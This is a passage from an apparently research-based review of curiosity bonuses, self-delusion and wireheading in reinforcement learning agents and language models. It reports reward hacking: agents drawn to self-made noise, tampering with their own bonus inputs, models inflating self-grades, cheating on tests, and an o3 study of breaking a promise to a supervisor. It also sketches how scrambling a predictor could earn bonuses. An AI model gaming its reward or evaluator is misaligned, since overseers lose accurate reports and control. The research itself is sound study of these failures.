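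The structure can disappear when the observer has more computing power. Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final state of rule 54 directly with one that could work through the intermediate states. With a small computing budget, the direct model did better, and it learned more as the budget grew, probably by recognising recurring patterns and how they collide. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step model did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the model had learned the simple rule. An agent with that much computing power would find little to learn in the display. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon, since extra computing power usually reveals more structure in natural data.

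Neither set of experiments shows a learner deluding itself. The language models did not choose which rule to study, and Lewandowski and colleagues' agent had no outside world to neglect. Interactivity differs from the knowledge seeker's objective. Lewandowski and colleagues state that, unlike curiosity based on information gain, it is not meant to produce an accurate model of the world. It also compares the learner only with a recent frozen copy, so an agent could earn the same score again by forgetting a pattern and relearning it. They do not discuss self-delusion, and applying their result to knowledge seekers is an extrapolation.

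Ring and Orseau's result matters because it implies that a knowledge seeker will keep observing the world. An agent that can make endless puzzles for itself might have little reason to do so. It could still gain real knowledge by studying rule 54, just as a mathematician does. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, learned a great deal from the rules alone.

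The claim may also hold for some agents that are not omniscient. If a bounded agent scored itself only on what it knew about the marbles in a cabinet, it would gain nothing by learning rule 54. But its designer would have to specify the marbles in advance, so the knowledge seeker would lose its advantage over Hibbard's agent.

### Making the learner choose

*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) came closest to testing a learner of this kind. In one setup, a controller network generated thought experiments, each a small neural network that received no input, ran until it halted and output yes or no. A second network, the model, predicted the answer from the experiment's parameters. The controller's reward was the information gain, measured as the change in the model's predictions for all stored experiments after further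 training.

Averaged over 20 runs, this reward declined steadily after a short initial phase. Herrmann and colleagues point out that some decline is expected, because each new experiment is a smaller addition to what the model has already seen. The controller also moved to slightly longer experiments, apparently because the model had learned to predict the short ones. The contrast with sustained interactivity may come from the scoring. Herrmann and colleagues' model keeps training on its old experiments, so relearning them earns little reward, whereas an interactivity seeker can benefit from forgetting.

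In another setup, the agent ran experiments in a simulated force field, where each step reduced its reward by 0.1, and the experiments helped it find a goal. Herrmann and colleagues expect that if physical actions are penalized much more than internal computation, most of an agent's early experiments may be thought experiments. They left combining the two setups to future work, so their agent never had to choose between studying the world and studying its own inventions.

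A direct test would reward agents for information gain and let them choose at every step between exploring a maze and watching a screen that ran a program the agent picked. The display would not depend on what the maze contained, and both options would require the same resources. Some agents could pick only programs like rule 15, others only programs like rule 30, and others only programs like rule 54. The researchers would record how long each agent watched the screen and then test what it knew about the maze.

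If bounded learners can satisfy themselves with novelty they produce, the agents with programs like rule 54 should neglect the maze while they could still learn from it, and return to it once they have enough computing power to predict the display without watching. If they explored the maze as thoroughly as the other agents, knowledge seeking would be more robust than the argument suggests.

The researchers could also prevent some agents from forgetting what they learned. If only the forgetful agents kept watching the screen, the main weakness would be limited memory, and more computing power alone would not fix it.

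## Curiosity bonuses in deep reinforcement learning

Engineers have built learners that seek novelty since the early 1990s, mostly because many tasks give a reward only after a long series of correct actions, which an agent acting at random may never complete. A curiosity bonus is extra reward for novelty, prediction error or learning progress, and it gives the agent something to learn from before it reaches the task's own reward.

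In most of these experiments, the agent is still separate from its environment. The game pauses while the neural networks compute, and no action can directly change their weights. However, the agents lack logical omniscience and a complete set of hypotheses. Their memory is also unreliable, because later training can overwrite what a network has learned.

### How an agent trains on a bonus

A typical agent has a policy network, which turns the latest observation into a probability for each action, and a predictor network, which forecasts the next observation. At each step t, the program uses the predictor to compute a bonus $r^i_t$ and adds it to the task reward $r^e_t$:

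$$r_t=r^e_t+\beta\,r^i_t$$

The weight β determines how much curiosity counts. After a batch of steps, the learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and less likely if they led to less. The predictor trains on the same batch, so its errors shrink in places the agent has visited. The highest bonuses are then elsewhere, and the policy gradually shifts towards them.

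In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on such a bonus in 54 environments, usually running 128 copies of an environment at once. They divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much its total varied, to keep its scale steady as the predictor improved. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, since it can reveal what the task is. Dying then carried no direct penalty, but the agents learned to avoid it because every new game starts in an area they can already predict.

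A universal agent uses its utility function to calculate which actions will score well, but a trained policy has no access to the formula for its bonus. Training only makes the policy more likely to repeat actions that earned the bonus before.

### Three families of bonus

The oldest family rewards prediction error. If x is an observation, a an action, φ a network that condenses an image into a short list of features, and f the predictor, the bonus is

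$$r^i_t=\lVert f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces curiosity bonuses to Schmidhuber's work in 1991 and notes that their problem with noise soon emerged. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) revived the idea for deep networks. Its agent crossed much of the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward.

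This bonus corresponds to the entropy-seeking version of the knowledge-seeking agent. Burda and colleagues derive the squared error from −log p, the surprise of an observation under a Gaussian forecast of fixed variance, and point out that even with a perfect predictor the expected bonus would equal the entropy of the outcome. The squared-error bonus also corresponds to the other entropy-seeking utility, −ξ(e). For an observation that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the best forecast is p and the expected squared error is p(1 − p). The expected bonus therefore stays at 0.25 per toss for a fair coin and 0.09 for a coin with p = 0.9, however many times they are tossed. The expected utility −ξ(e) is 2p(1 − p) − 1, so it ranks such coins in the same order.

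In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) changed the predictor's target to the output of a second network, whose fixed random weights turn each observation into a list of numbers. This target depends only on the current image, so a familiar image produces no bonus, even if its arrival was unpredictable. A coin flip that selects one of two familiar pictures therefore soon stops producing a bonus. Static almost never shows the same image twice, though, so it may continue to produce a bonus with every frame.

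Information gain is the second family. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, value an action by how much the next observation should reveal about the unknown parameters of the environment. This is the objective of the information-gain version of the knowledge seeker, applied to a narrower set of hypotheses. Exact beliefs about the weights of a deep network are too expensive to compute, so engineers often train an ensemble of M predictors and reward their disagreement:

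$$r^i_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\lVert \mu_k(s_t,a_t)-\bar\mu(s_t,a_t)\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_k$ is predictor k's forecast from state s and action a, and $\bar\mu$ is the average forecast. For static, all the predictors should eventually forecast the same average grey, so the bonus should vanish. This shared forecast plays the same role as the hypothesis that a coin is fair, which the ideal agent needs before it can lose interest in noise.

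Random network distillation is also related to this family. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that the method's expected error equals the variance of an ensemble, though only for idealised networks of infinite width.

The third family rewards learning progress, the drop in the predictor's error e as its weights change from θ to θ′:

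$$r^i_t=e(s_t,a_t\mid\theta)-e(s_t,a_t\mid\theta')$$

This measure is related to information gain but is based on improvement in the learner's forecasts. An ideal learner's forecasts change only when its beliefs do, so both measures are zero once it has nothing left to learn. Before then, they can assign different values to the same change in beliefs.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that the way learning is measured matters even for ideal agents. One of its examples has 16 equally likely worlds, described by four bits. An agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain favours the first option, by 4 bits to 3. If the score is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the worlds' probabilities, learning all four bits at once scores 1.875, while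 learning three bits separately scores 1 for each bit, or 3 in total. An agent that maximises this score therefore prefers the option that teaches it less.

Viteri and colleagues also compared optimal policies in a world with an alarm that may never ring. At the start, the agent either inspects the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or permanently switches on a display of random digits and colours. Under both entropy-seeking objectives, the optimal agent chooses the display, whatever the discount factor. It does the same under a bonus based on counting how often each observation has occurred, if it plans at least 64 steps ahead. Under discounted information gain, it chooses inspection. These results assume perfect optimisation, so they confirm how the objectives differ but not what a network would learn to do.

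### A television with a remote control

The best-known experiment on curiosity and noise came from a study in which curiosity mostly worked well. With no task reward, Burda and colleagues' agents scored more points than a random player in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on the features used to compute the curiosity bonus. An agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. When a curiosity-driven agent controlled both paddles in two-player Pong, the rallies became so long that the emulator malfunctioned and cycled randomly through background colours.

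Noise had not captured the agents in any of these games, so Burda and colleagues built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms where it might. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, but agents that also received a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

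The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with random features and with features trained to reveal which action the agent had taken. In long runs, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. An ideal entropy seeker with no other objective would have stayed with the television, but the task reward gave these agents a reason to leave it.

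The action-based features did not help because the agent could change the screen with the remote control. They were meant to ignore whatever the agent cannot influence, such as leaves moving in the wind. When the agent presses a button, the change on the screen is evidence of that action, so the features have to represent the screen.

The remote control also makes the television work like a delusion box that emits noise. When the agent presses the button in the maze, a random picture replaces part of its view, so the agent produces its own surprises. Unlike a delusion box, which works everywhere and can replace the whole view, the television hangs in one place and covers only part of it. The agent also cannot choose the program, which always produces noise.

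### How much noise costs each bonus

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured the damage in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random picture at every visit. The agent started on the boundary, on the random side, and moved one cell at a time for 35,000 steps. The researchers then tested how well its predictor knew the left half, and the table gives the average error over five runs.

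| What the agent sought | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the picture | 6.84 ± 0.21 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 ± 0.79 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 ± 0.40 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 ± 0.38 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the position | 2.22 ± 0.11 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 ± 0.08 |
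| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 ± 0.06 |

Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of about 7.07, so the agent that sought prediction error had learned essentially nothing about the left half. Four of the bonuses did worse than random moves, which are a strong baseline here because the grid has no walls and a random walk soon reaches the learnable half. Random network distillation worked acceptably when given only the agent's position, which is never noisy, but failed when given the pictures.

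Curiosity-Critic subtracts an estimate of the error that would remain after all possible learning. Learning Progress Monitoring, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, introduced, instead estimates how large the error would have been before the latest round of training:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Learning Progress Monitoring:}\quad & r^i=\hat e_{\text{before}}-e_{\text{now}}\\
\text{Curiosity-Critic:}\quad & r^i=e_{\text{now}}-\hat e_{\text{final}}
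\end{aligned}$$

In both cases a second network produces the estimate, marked with a hat. Learning Progress Monitoring uses the logarithm of the squared error. Predicting how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting the thing itself. Curiosity-Critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5 per cent of the true value after about 400 steps, long before the predictor had learned the left half. In the last 5,000 steps the agent spent 70.9 per cent of its time in the learnable left half, compared with 95.3 per cent for the version given the true noise level.

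Hou and colleagues tested their bonus with noise that the agent could trigger. In one task, the agent drove a small car in a valley and had an extra control. Whenever the agent set this control above zero, the car froze and the observation became random numbers. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

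| Bonus | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with action-based features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9 |
| Distance-based novelty (EME) | 89.2 | 32.5 | 63.6 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| Novelty measured by distance in time (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 | 34.9 |
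| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1 |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4 |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least, but its lead over the ensemble when noise was present is small compared with the spread between runs, which was about 15 points for Learning Progress Monitoring and 5 for the ensemble. Without noise, four of the older bonuses covered more ground than it did. It did better in a maze with 2,176 places to visit, where an idle action replaced the camera image with a random photograph. It reached 1,340 places, the most of any method. In the Atari game Space Invaders with the same kind of noise, its score fell by 3.9 per cent, while the bonus that had scored best without noise scored nothing.

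Ensembles held up better in experiments by Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*. In three grid-world tasks with distracting noise that depended on the agent's actions, random network distillation, prediction error and three other bonuses fell to almost no successes. Only the two agents that relied purely on ensemble disagreement kept succeeding. The older bonuses do not always fail under noise, however, since random network distillation kept most of its coverage in a noisy button-pressing puzzle.

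*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes another possible solution, an agent whose bonus depends on learned representations of how observations follow one another in time. The agent visited every cell of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region.

The main empirical pattern thus fits the earlier theory of knowledge-seeking agents. Bonuses for raw surprise draw agents to noise, a problem that bonuses for reducible error or disagreement largely avoid. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter published the ideal version of this remedy in 2013, though Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding improvement in 1991.

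### Curiosity in language models

Curiosity bonuses are also used to train language models. Developers often train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and raise the probability of the solutions that pass. This can only reinforce solutions the model already produces, so many groups add a reward for variety. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses for uncertainty, rarely seen outcomes, random network distillation error and novelty in the model's internal activations.

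*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes a method called CDE, which combines new forms of the surprise and ensemble signals. The surprise signal is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text, and the ensemble signal is the disagreement among several networks that estimate future reward.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, report a failure that closely resembles capture by noise, except that the model could produce the noise itself. They trained small predictors to imitate fixed random networks applied to the language model's internal activations, and used the prediction error as the bonus. When every solution could earn the bonus, training became unstable, because the model could raise its reward by writing "novel garbage".

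Restricting the bonus to correct solutions removed that incentive, but adding it directly to ordinary training still made the model worse at general knowledge. The checker covers only mathematics, so it cannot detect or repair declines in other areas. To fix this, Punjwani and Goldblum train separate explorer models on the bonus. A student model then learns from at most 500 of the explorers' solutions per round, all correct, finished and free of repetitive loops. The student also trains further without any bonus.

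In tests on three small models, the students solved more mathematics problems than models given standard training for four times as many steps. Unlike the remedy in the theory, this one leaves the curious agent as easily distracted as before and lets only checked results reach the model that people will use.

The setup also becomes self-referential if the activations come from the model being trained. Every update then changes the novelty predictor's inputs, so a familiar solution could begin to register as new even though its text had not changed. Taking the activations from a frozen copy of the model would avoid this.

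Curiosity signals can also discourage novelty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes high prediction error when choosing among a language model's answers, on the grounds that unfamiliar answers are more likely to exploit flaws in the reward.

### What the theory leaves out

Unlike a universal agent, which never has to reread a card, a neural network can forget what it has learned, and no family of bonuses fully accounts for this. Suppose that training in one room of a maze cuts the predictor's error there from 8 to 2, for a total learning-progress bonus of 6. The agent then leaves, and as the predictor trains on other rooms, its error in the first room rises back to 8. This doesn't reduce the agent's total bonus, because the program computes the bonus only for the step the agent is taking. When the agent returns, it can earn another 6 by learning the same things again, much as an interactivity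 seeker can.

Bhaskara and Wang knew that training on new experience can undo earlier learning. They derived their bonus from the change in the predictor's total error over everything the agent has visited, which counts forgetting as a loss. But the formula they use in practice compares the present error with the final one. In the example, it would reward the second visit to a forgotten room as highly as the first.

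A bonus can also fade while the agent still has more to learn. For an ideal agent, the expected information gain from an action is zero only if there is nothing to learn from it. With random network distillation, according to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the signal disappears as the predictor learns to imitate its target in general. The predictor may then imitate the target correctly even in rooms the agent has never entered, so the agent has no reason to visit them. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) adds that nobody can predict how quickly the bonus will shrink with repeated visits, because this depends on the details of training.

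The predictor can fail in the other direction if it loses its ability to learn, because its errors then stay high in places the agent has visited often. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that preserving this ability was important for reliable exploration.

Even a bonus that fades because the agent has little left to learn may keep steering it. Burda and colleagues, like many others, rescale each batch so that the differences between better and worse actions have a standard deviation of 1. An ideal agent with nothing left to learn is indifferent between its actions, but in a trained agent with no other reward, this rescaling can magnify tiny leftover differences until they matter as much as real discoveries did earlier.

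Many of those leftovers are estimation errors that look like information. Suppose each predictor in an ensemble moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards every coin toss it trains on, and each trains on different tosses. If the coin is fair, the forecasts never settle and keep a variance of about 0.013. If the predictors start with a variance of 0.25 about a hidden bit that never changes, their variance about the bit falls below that level after 14 looks. From then on, the agent gets a larger bonus for watching the coin than for looking at the bit. Smaller training steps would reduce the effect but slow learning. This may be one reason ensemble agents lost a third of their coverage in Hou and colleagues' noisy valley, although in principle disagreement about pure noise should vanish.

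One-step learning progress has a similar flaw. If the forecast is 0.5 and the coin lands on 1, a training step that closes a tenth of the gap moves the forecast to 0.55 and cuts the error *on that toss* from 0.5 to 0.45. The agent gets a bonus of 0.05, but the next toss is no more predictable. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this bonus's poor performance to the unreliability of a single measurement, but the example suggests that it would also reward noise on average. Their critic learns from the same errors, measured after the predictor has trained on the observation, so it probably has a little of the same problem. Learning Progress Monitoring avoids it by testing the predictor on observations it has not yet trained on.

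Hou and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of noise, that their bonus is zero exactly when information gain is zero and never falls below a fixed multiple of that gain. They call the bonus a monotone indicator of information gain. But the inequality sets no upper limit on the bonus, so it does not rule out a large bonus for little information.

Planning is the largest gap between the universal agents and their trained relatives. Sun and colleagues define the value of an action a after history h, with τ steps left, as

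$$q^{\tau}(h,a)=g(a\mid h)+\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{a'}q^{\tau-1}(hao,a')\Big]$$

Here g is the expected information gain of the action, and hao is the history extended by that action and its result o. The second term uses the beliefs the agent will have after seeing o, so if it plans to look at a card twice, the second look is worth nothing. With 4 actions and 10 possible observations, planning 15 steps ahead this way means considering about 10²⁴ cases.

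Most curious agents instead learn to predict future bonuses from past ones, or plan with a predictor that stays the same throughout the plan. If the ensemble's disagreement about the card is 0.25, a plan to look at it 15 times appears to be worth 3.75, even though the first look would remove the disagreement.

Joseph and colleagues' method comes closer. Their agent simulates sequences of about 15 steps and rewards each step only for disagreement that the earlier steps would not already have resolved, so a second look at the card adds almost nothing. In one maze task, this agent had about ten times as many successes as an agent with the same ensemble but without this correction. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, removing the correction slowed exploration but did not stop it.

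The lack of such planning affects safety as well as speed. The ideal information-gain agent leaves a dangerous door until last because it can predict how much it would still learn elsewhere. A policy trained on past bonuses has learned nothing about a door it has never opened, so the theorem about avoiding traps does not apply to it.

### Could a curious agent alter its own observations?

Hou and colleagues' noise tests come close to a real delusion box. An idle action in their maze, or the extra control in the valley, replaces the agent's true observation with one unconnected to the world. In Ring and Orseau's terms, the agent can choose between a program that passes observations through and one that returns random observations. Agents seeking prediction error often chose the random program, as an entropy seeker would in theory, while the information-gain and learning-progress agents used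 it less or recovered sooner.

But noise is the only program that the information-gain version already resists in theory. A bounded learner seems most vulnerable to a screen full of patterns that its network could keep learning from, and none of these tests includes one. The agent also never writes its own program in these tests.

*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes experiments in which agents would receive a bonus for learning progress and could spend resources on changing their own sensors. Observation, action, computation and memory would also use up resources. Csaky predicts that the agents would improve their sensors as long as this helped them learn more, and names two outcomes that would count against the prediction: an agent that never spends resources on its sensors, and one that does so no matter how much it uses. Ring and Orseau's work suggests a third, an agent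 that changes its sensors to supply data that is easy to learn from instead of a clearer view of its environment. The proposal has not yet produced results.

No published experiment appears to let a curiosity-trained agent alter its own predictor. In the closest experiment, from *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an agent could tamper with the quantities used to compute its bonus. The agent had three "needs" that grew over time: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. It earned a bonus whenever a need fell. One extra action set all three needs to zero.

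An agent can earn at most 0.75 in bonuses per episode, whether by tampering or otherwise, because the bonuses add up to the level of need at the start minus the level at the end. Finding the key, unlocking the door and reaching the goal earns more than that. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each of two tasks, and in every layout some route to the goal earned more than an agent could get without solving the task. The best policy would press the button once or twice and still go to the goal.

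The trained agents did not find that policy. In the main task, only 2 of 80 training runs with the extra action solved it, compared with 71 of 80 without. In the other task, none of the 20 runs with the extra action succeeded, while all 20 without it did. In one comparison, agents with the bonus and the extra action did worse than agents with no bonus, succeeding in 1 run of 20 rather than 11. A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored success in every run.

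This result is awkward for the theory of universal agents. Ring and Orseau asked what a perfect optimiser would do, on the natural assumption that capable learners would come to behave similarly. Here the perfect optimiser would have been almost harmless, and the failure came from the learning process. So even if an ideal knowledge seeker would leave some device alone, a network trained on a similar bonus might not.

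The formulas indicate what to look for if someone gave a curious agent access to its predictor. With a prediction-error bonus, scrambling the weights would make everything surprising again. With an ensemble, scrambling each member differently would make them disagree about rooms the agent knows well. With learning progress, restoring an old copy of the weights would let the agent earn its past bonuses again. All three bonuses would reward the agent for destroying what it had learned, and a policy that tries random actions early in training could easily discover this tampering by chance.

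## Learners that can reach their own reward

Ring and Orseau's reward seeker uses the delusion box because it calculates that doing so will yield the most reward, whereas a trained network might use it only out of habit. That difference affects how much of the theory, for both knowledge seekers and reward seekers, applies to machines people can build.

### True reward and observed reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in a form that fits ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent's action leads to a state s of the world. A principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state and issues the true reward ř = u\*(s), where u\* is the principal's utility function. The agent never sees this number. It receives

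$$r=d_s(\check r)$$

where the delusion function $d_s$ is itself part of the state. Normally it passes the reward through unchanged. If a chess program has rigged its sensor to report a win whatever happens, $d_s$ returns 1 for every true reward.

A reward seeker maximises r, so it will rig the sensor if it can. An agent that maximised u\*(s) would play chess, but someone would first have to write u\* down. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider an agent that does not know u\*, treats each reward as evidence about it, and tries to maximise it. They prove that such an agent values every action exactly as the reward seeker does, so this change alone does not remove the incentive to rig the sensor.

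In their example, the agent can either end a game neutrally or lose it. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. The neutral ending is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to show 1, the rigged evidence will make the second function appear correct, as if the judge had wanted the agent to lose, so the agent expects a score of 1.

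Their remedy is to let the agent take an action only if, in every state that could follow, it expects to see each reward with the same probability it gives to that reward being the true one. Rigging the sensor fails this test, because the agent would be certain to see a 1 but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that a lost game is worth 1. With an unrigged sensor, losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral ending.

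In a toy world of 20 states, the reward seeker always chose a state with a rigged sensor. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with accurate sensors. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and designers would still have to ensure that the agent's two sets of beliefs agree wherever the sensor works. The rule also permits some harmless delusions, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in the neutral ending, where 0 is the correct reading.

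This restriction resembles the reason a knowledge seeker does not use the delusion box, because both agents judge a display by what they believed before they arranged it.

### Six places to interfere

A reward sensor is one of the parts an agent might reach. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) lists six such parts, using diagrams of cause and effect inside an agent.

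| What the agent alters | What the altered part does | When this can raise reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Delivers the largest possible number | Whenever the agent seeks reward |
| Reward function | Gives every state the largest reward | Whenever the agent seeks reward |
| Observation signal | Shows the most rewarding view | If reward depends on observations |
| Observation function | Turns every state into that view | If reward depends on observations |
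| Belief | Contains whatever earns most | If reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief update | Treats any evidence as support for that belief | If reward depends on beliefs |

A cleaning robot that loses reward for seeing dirt has a reason to close its eyes. Under Hibbard's remedy, the designers would reward the robot for what it believes about the dirt, so closing its eyes would no longer help. But if the robot can edit the memory address where that belief is stored, it can avoid losing reward by writing there that the floor is clean.

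The second row of the table needs a qualification. An agent has an incentive to alter its reward function only if it will score the future by the altered function, and the realistic agents in the 2016 self-modification theorem do not score it that way.

Majha and colleagues extended Aslanides's demonstration maze to cover the first four rows, on grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide. Their agents approximated AIXI with limited computing power and sometimes missed the tile that allowed tampering, but they used it consistently when they could plan far enough ahead. These agents search explicitly for reward, so the result confirms the theory for planners. Majha and colleagues reported no such tests for the two rows on beliefs.

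Majha and colleagues also define an agent as dualistic if its actions directly affect only the state of the world, and partially embedded if its actions can also affect its observations, rewards or beliefs. A partially embedded agent is vulnerable to wireheading if this extra access changes the policies open to it. They concede that this definition may cover desirable behaviour, such as an agent improving the way it collects data. This is a serious drawback for knowledge seekers, because they should do things like fit themselves with better cameras.

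### Models that mark their own work

Language models often evaluate their own answers during training, which gives them a simple way to affect their reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first worked out a condition under which manipulation beats honest work. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In every state, the agent has a manipulating action $a_w$ with an expected reward of 1, while no action that merely does the task has an expected reward above some limit $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. Lemma 1 then says that for any task action a and any discount factor γ,

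$$Q^*(s,a_w)-Q^*(s,a)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\Big(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

If γ is 0.9 and honest work earns at most 0.8, manipulating at every step is worth 10. Doing the task once and manipulating from then on is worth at most 0.8 + 9 = 9.8. Every honest step earns the agent at least 0.2 less than manipulating would. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker first had to become confident that it had a box, but this agent has no such doubt.

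Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions, each for 500 rounds.

- *Control*: an external measure of the answer's quality set the reward.
- *Honest*: the model also graded its own answer, but the external measure still set the reward.
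- *Selfgrade*: the model's own grade was the reward.

Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 under Selfgrade and about 0.55 under Honest. Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 under Control. For film reviews, inflation was lower, at about 0.20 under Selfgrade and close to zero or negative under Honest.

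The figure of 0.55 probably overstates how much the models inflated their grades. Accuracy here meant word overlap with a reference summary, and even the Control model scored only about 0.20, so a model that graded its own decent summary 0.75 would count as inflating its grade by 0.55. The difference between Honest and Selfgrade is more reliable because the two conditions used the same prompt and measure and differed only in what the grade controlled.

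This did not require any model to want a high grade. High grades received above-average reward under Selfgrade, so training made them more common. Answer quality had no effect on the reward, so nothing in training kept it from getting worse.

Mistral still got about three-quarters of its sums right under Selfgrade. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. But correct sums earned no reward in that condition, so Mistral seems more likely to have kept an ability it already had.

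### A training signal need not be a goal

*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from research on reward tampering that an agent will try to shape the process that evaluates it, including the people who run it, as it would any other part of the world. This describes an agent that plans to obtain reward, and the self-grading experiment does not show that its models planned to obtain reward.

A Selfgrade model that sought reward and one that had only learned a habit of giving itself full marks would be indistinguishable until someone told them that only low grades would now earn reward. The reward-seeking model would then switch to low grades at once, while the other would keep giving itself full marks until further training wore the habit away.

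The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training on reward does not generally produce an agent whose main aim is reward. In Turner's account, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computation led up to it. When a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its network was probably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens those computations. Training selects for high reward, but just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a full bin.

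Turner adds that a robot that had come to care about tidiness would have a reason to leave its own reward button alone, because it could foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and neglect the rubbish. The realistic agents of the self-modification theorem reason the same way. Turner makes an exception for AIXI, which explicitly searches for reward and would therefore seize it.

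Since then, many language models have learned to cheat on tests, which some readers took as a refutation of the claim that reward is not the optimization target. Turner (2025), in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, replies that the cheating is almost never aimed at the reward itself. A model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an unintended solution to the task, whereas a model that overwrites its reward is pursuing reward directly. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model, step by step, to alter its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

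That count is good evidence about one model, but weaker evidence about what happens once tampering has been rewarded many times in training. In the self-grading experiment, the models could get a higher reward just by writing a different number, and with training they soon did so routinely.

According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern raises the more fundamental objection that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Gwern argues that an algorithm that does no planning can still produce a network that plans.

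Suppose one lever gives a reward three times in four and another gives one once in four, with a 1 per cent chance before each pull that the two rates swap. A network with no memory and no input can only learn to favour one lever, and after a swap it keeps pulling that lever until further training changes its preference. If the network instead receives a record of its past pulls and rewards, and is trained in the same way through thousands of swaps, the best policy it can learn is to change levers after about four failures in a row. It can do this with its weights frozen because the network now contains the rule for following the reward.

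Turner has conceded that models that have read large amounts of human text already know what reward is when reinforcement learning starts, and that training could therefore strengthen thoughts about it from the beginning. Turner now thinks reward seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

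One commenter on Turner's post found it plausible that AI systems would pursue reward itself, since many people would probably try wireheading if it were reliable. Another doubted that it matters whether a model pursues reward itself or cheats on its task, because the two are about equally troublesome except in the rare case where the model can overwrite its reward directly. That may be right for most practical purposes, but self-delusion is an example of that rare case.

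In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a test very like the one imagined for the Selfgrade model. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then complete a coding task that tempted it to break the promise.

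| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
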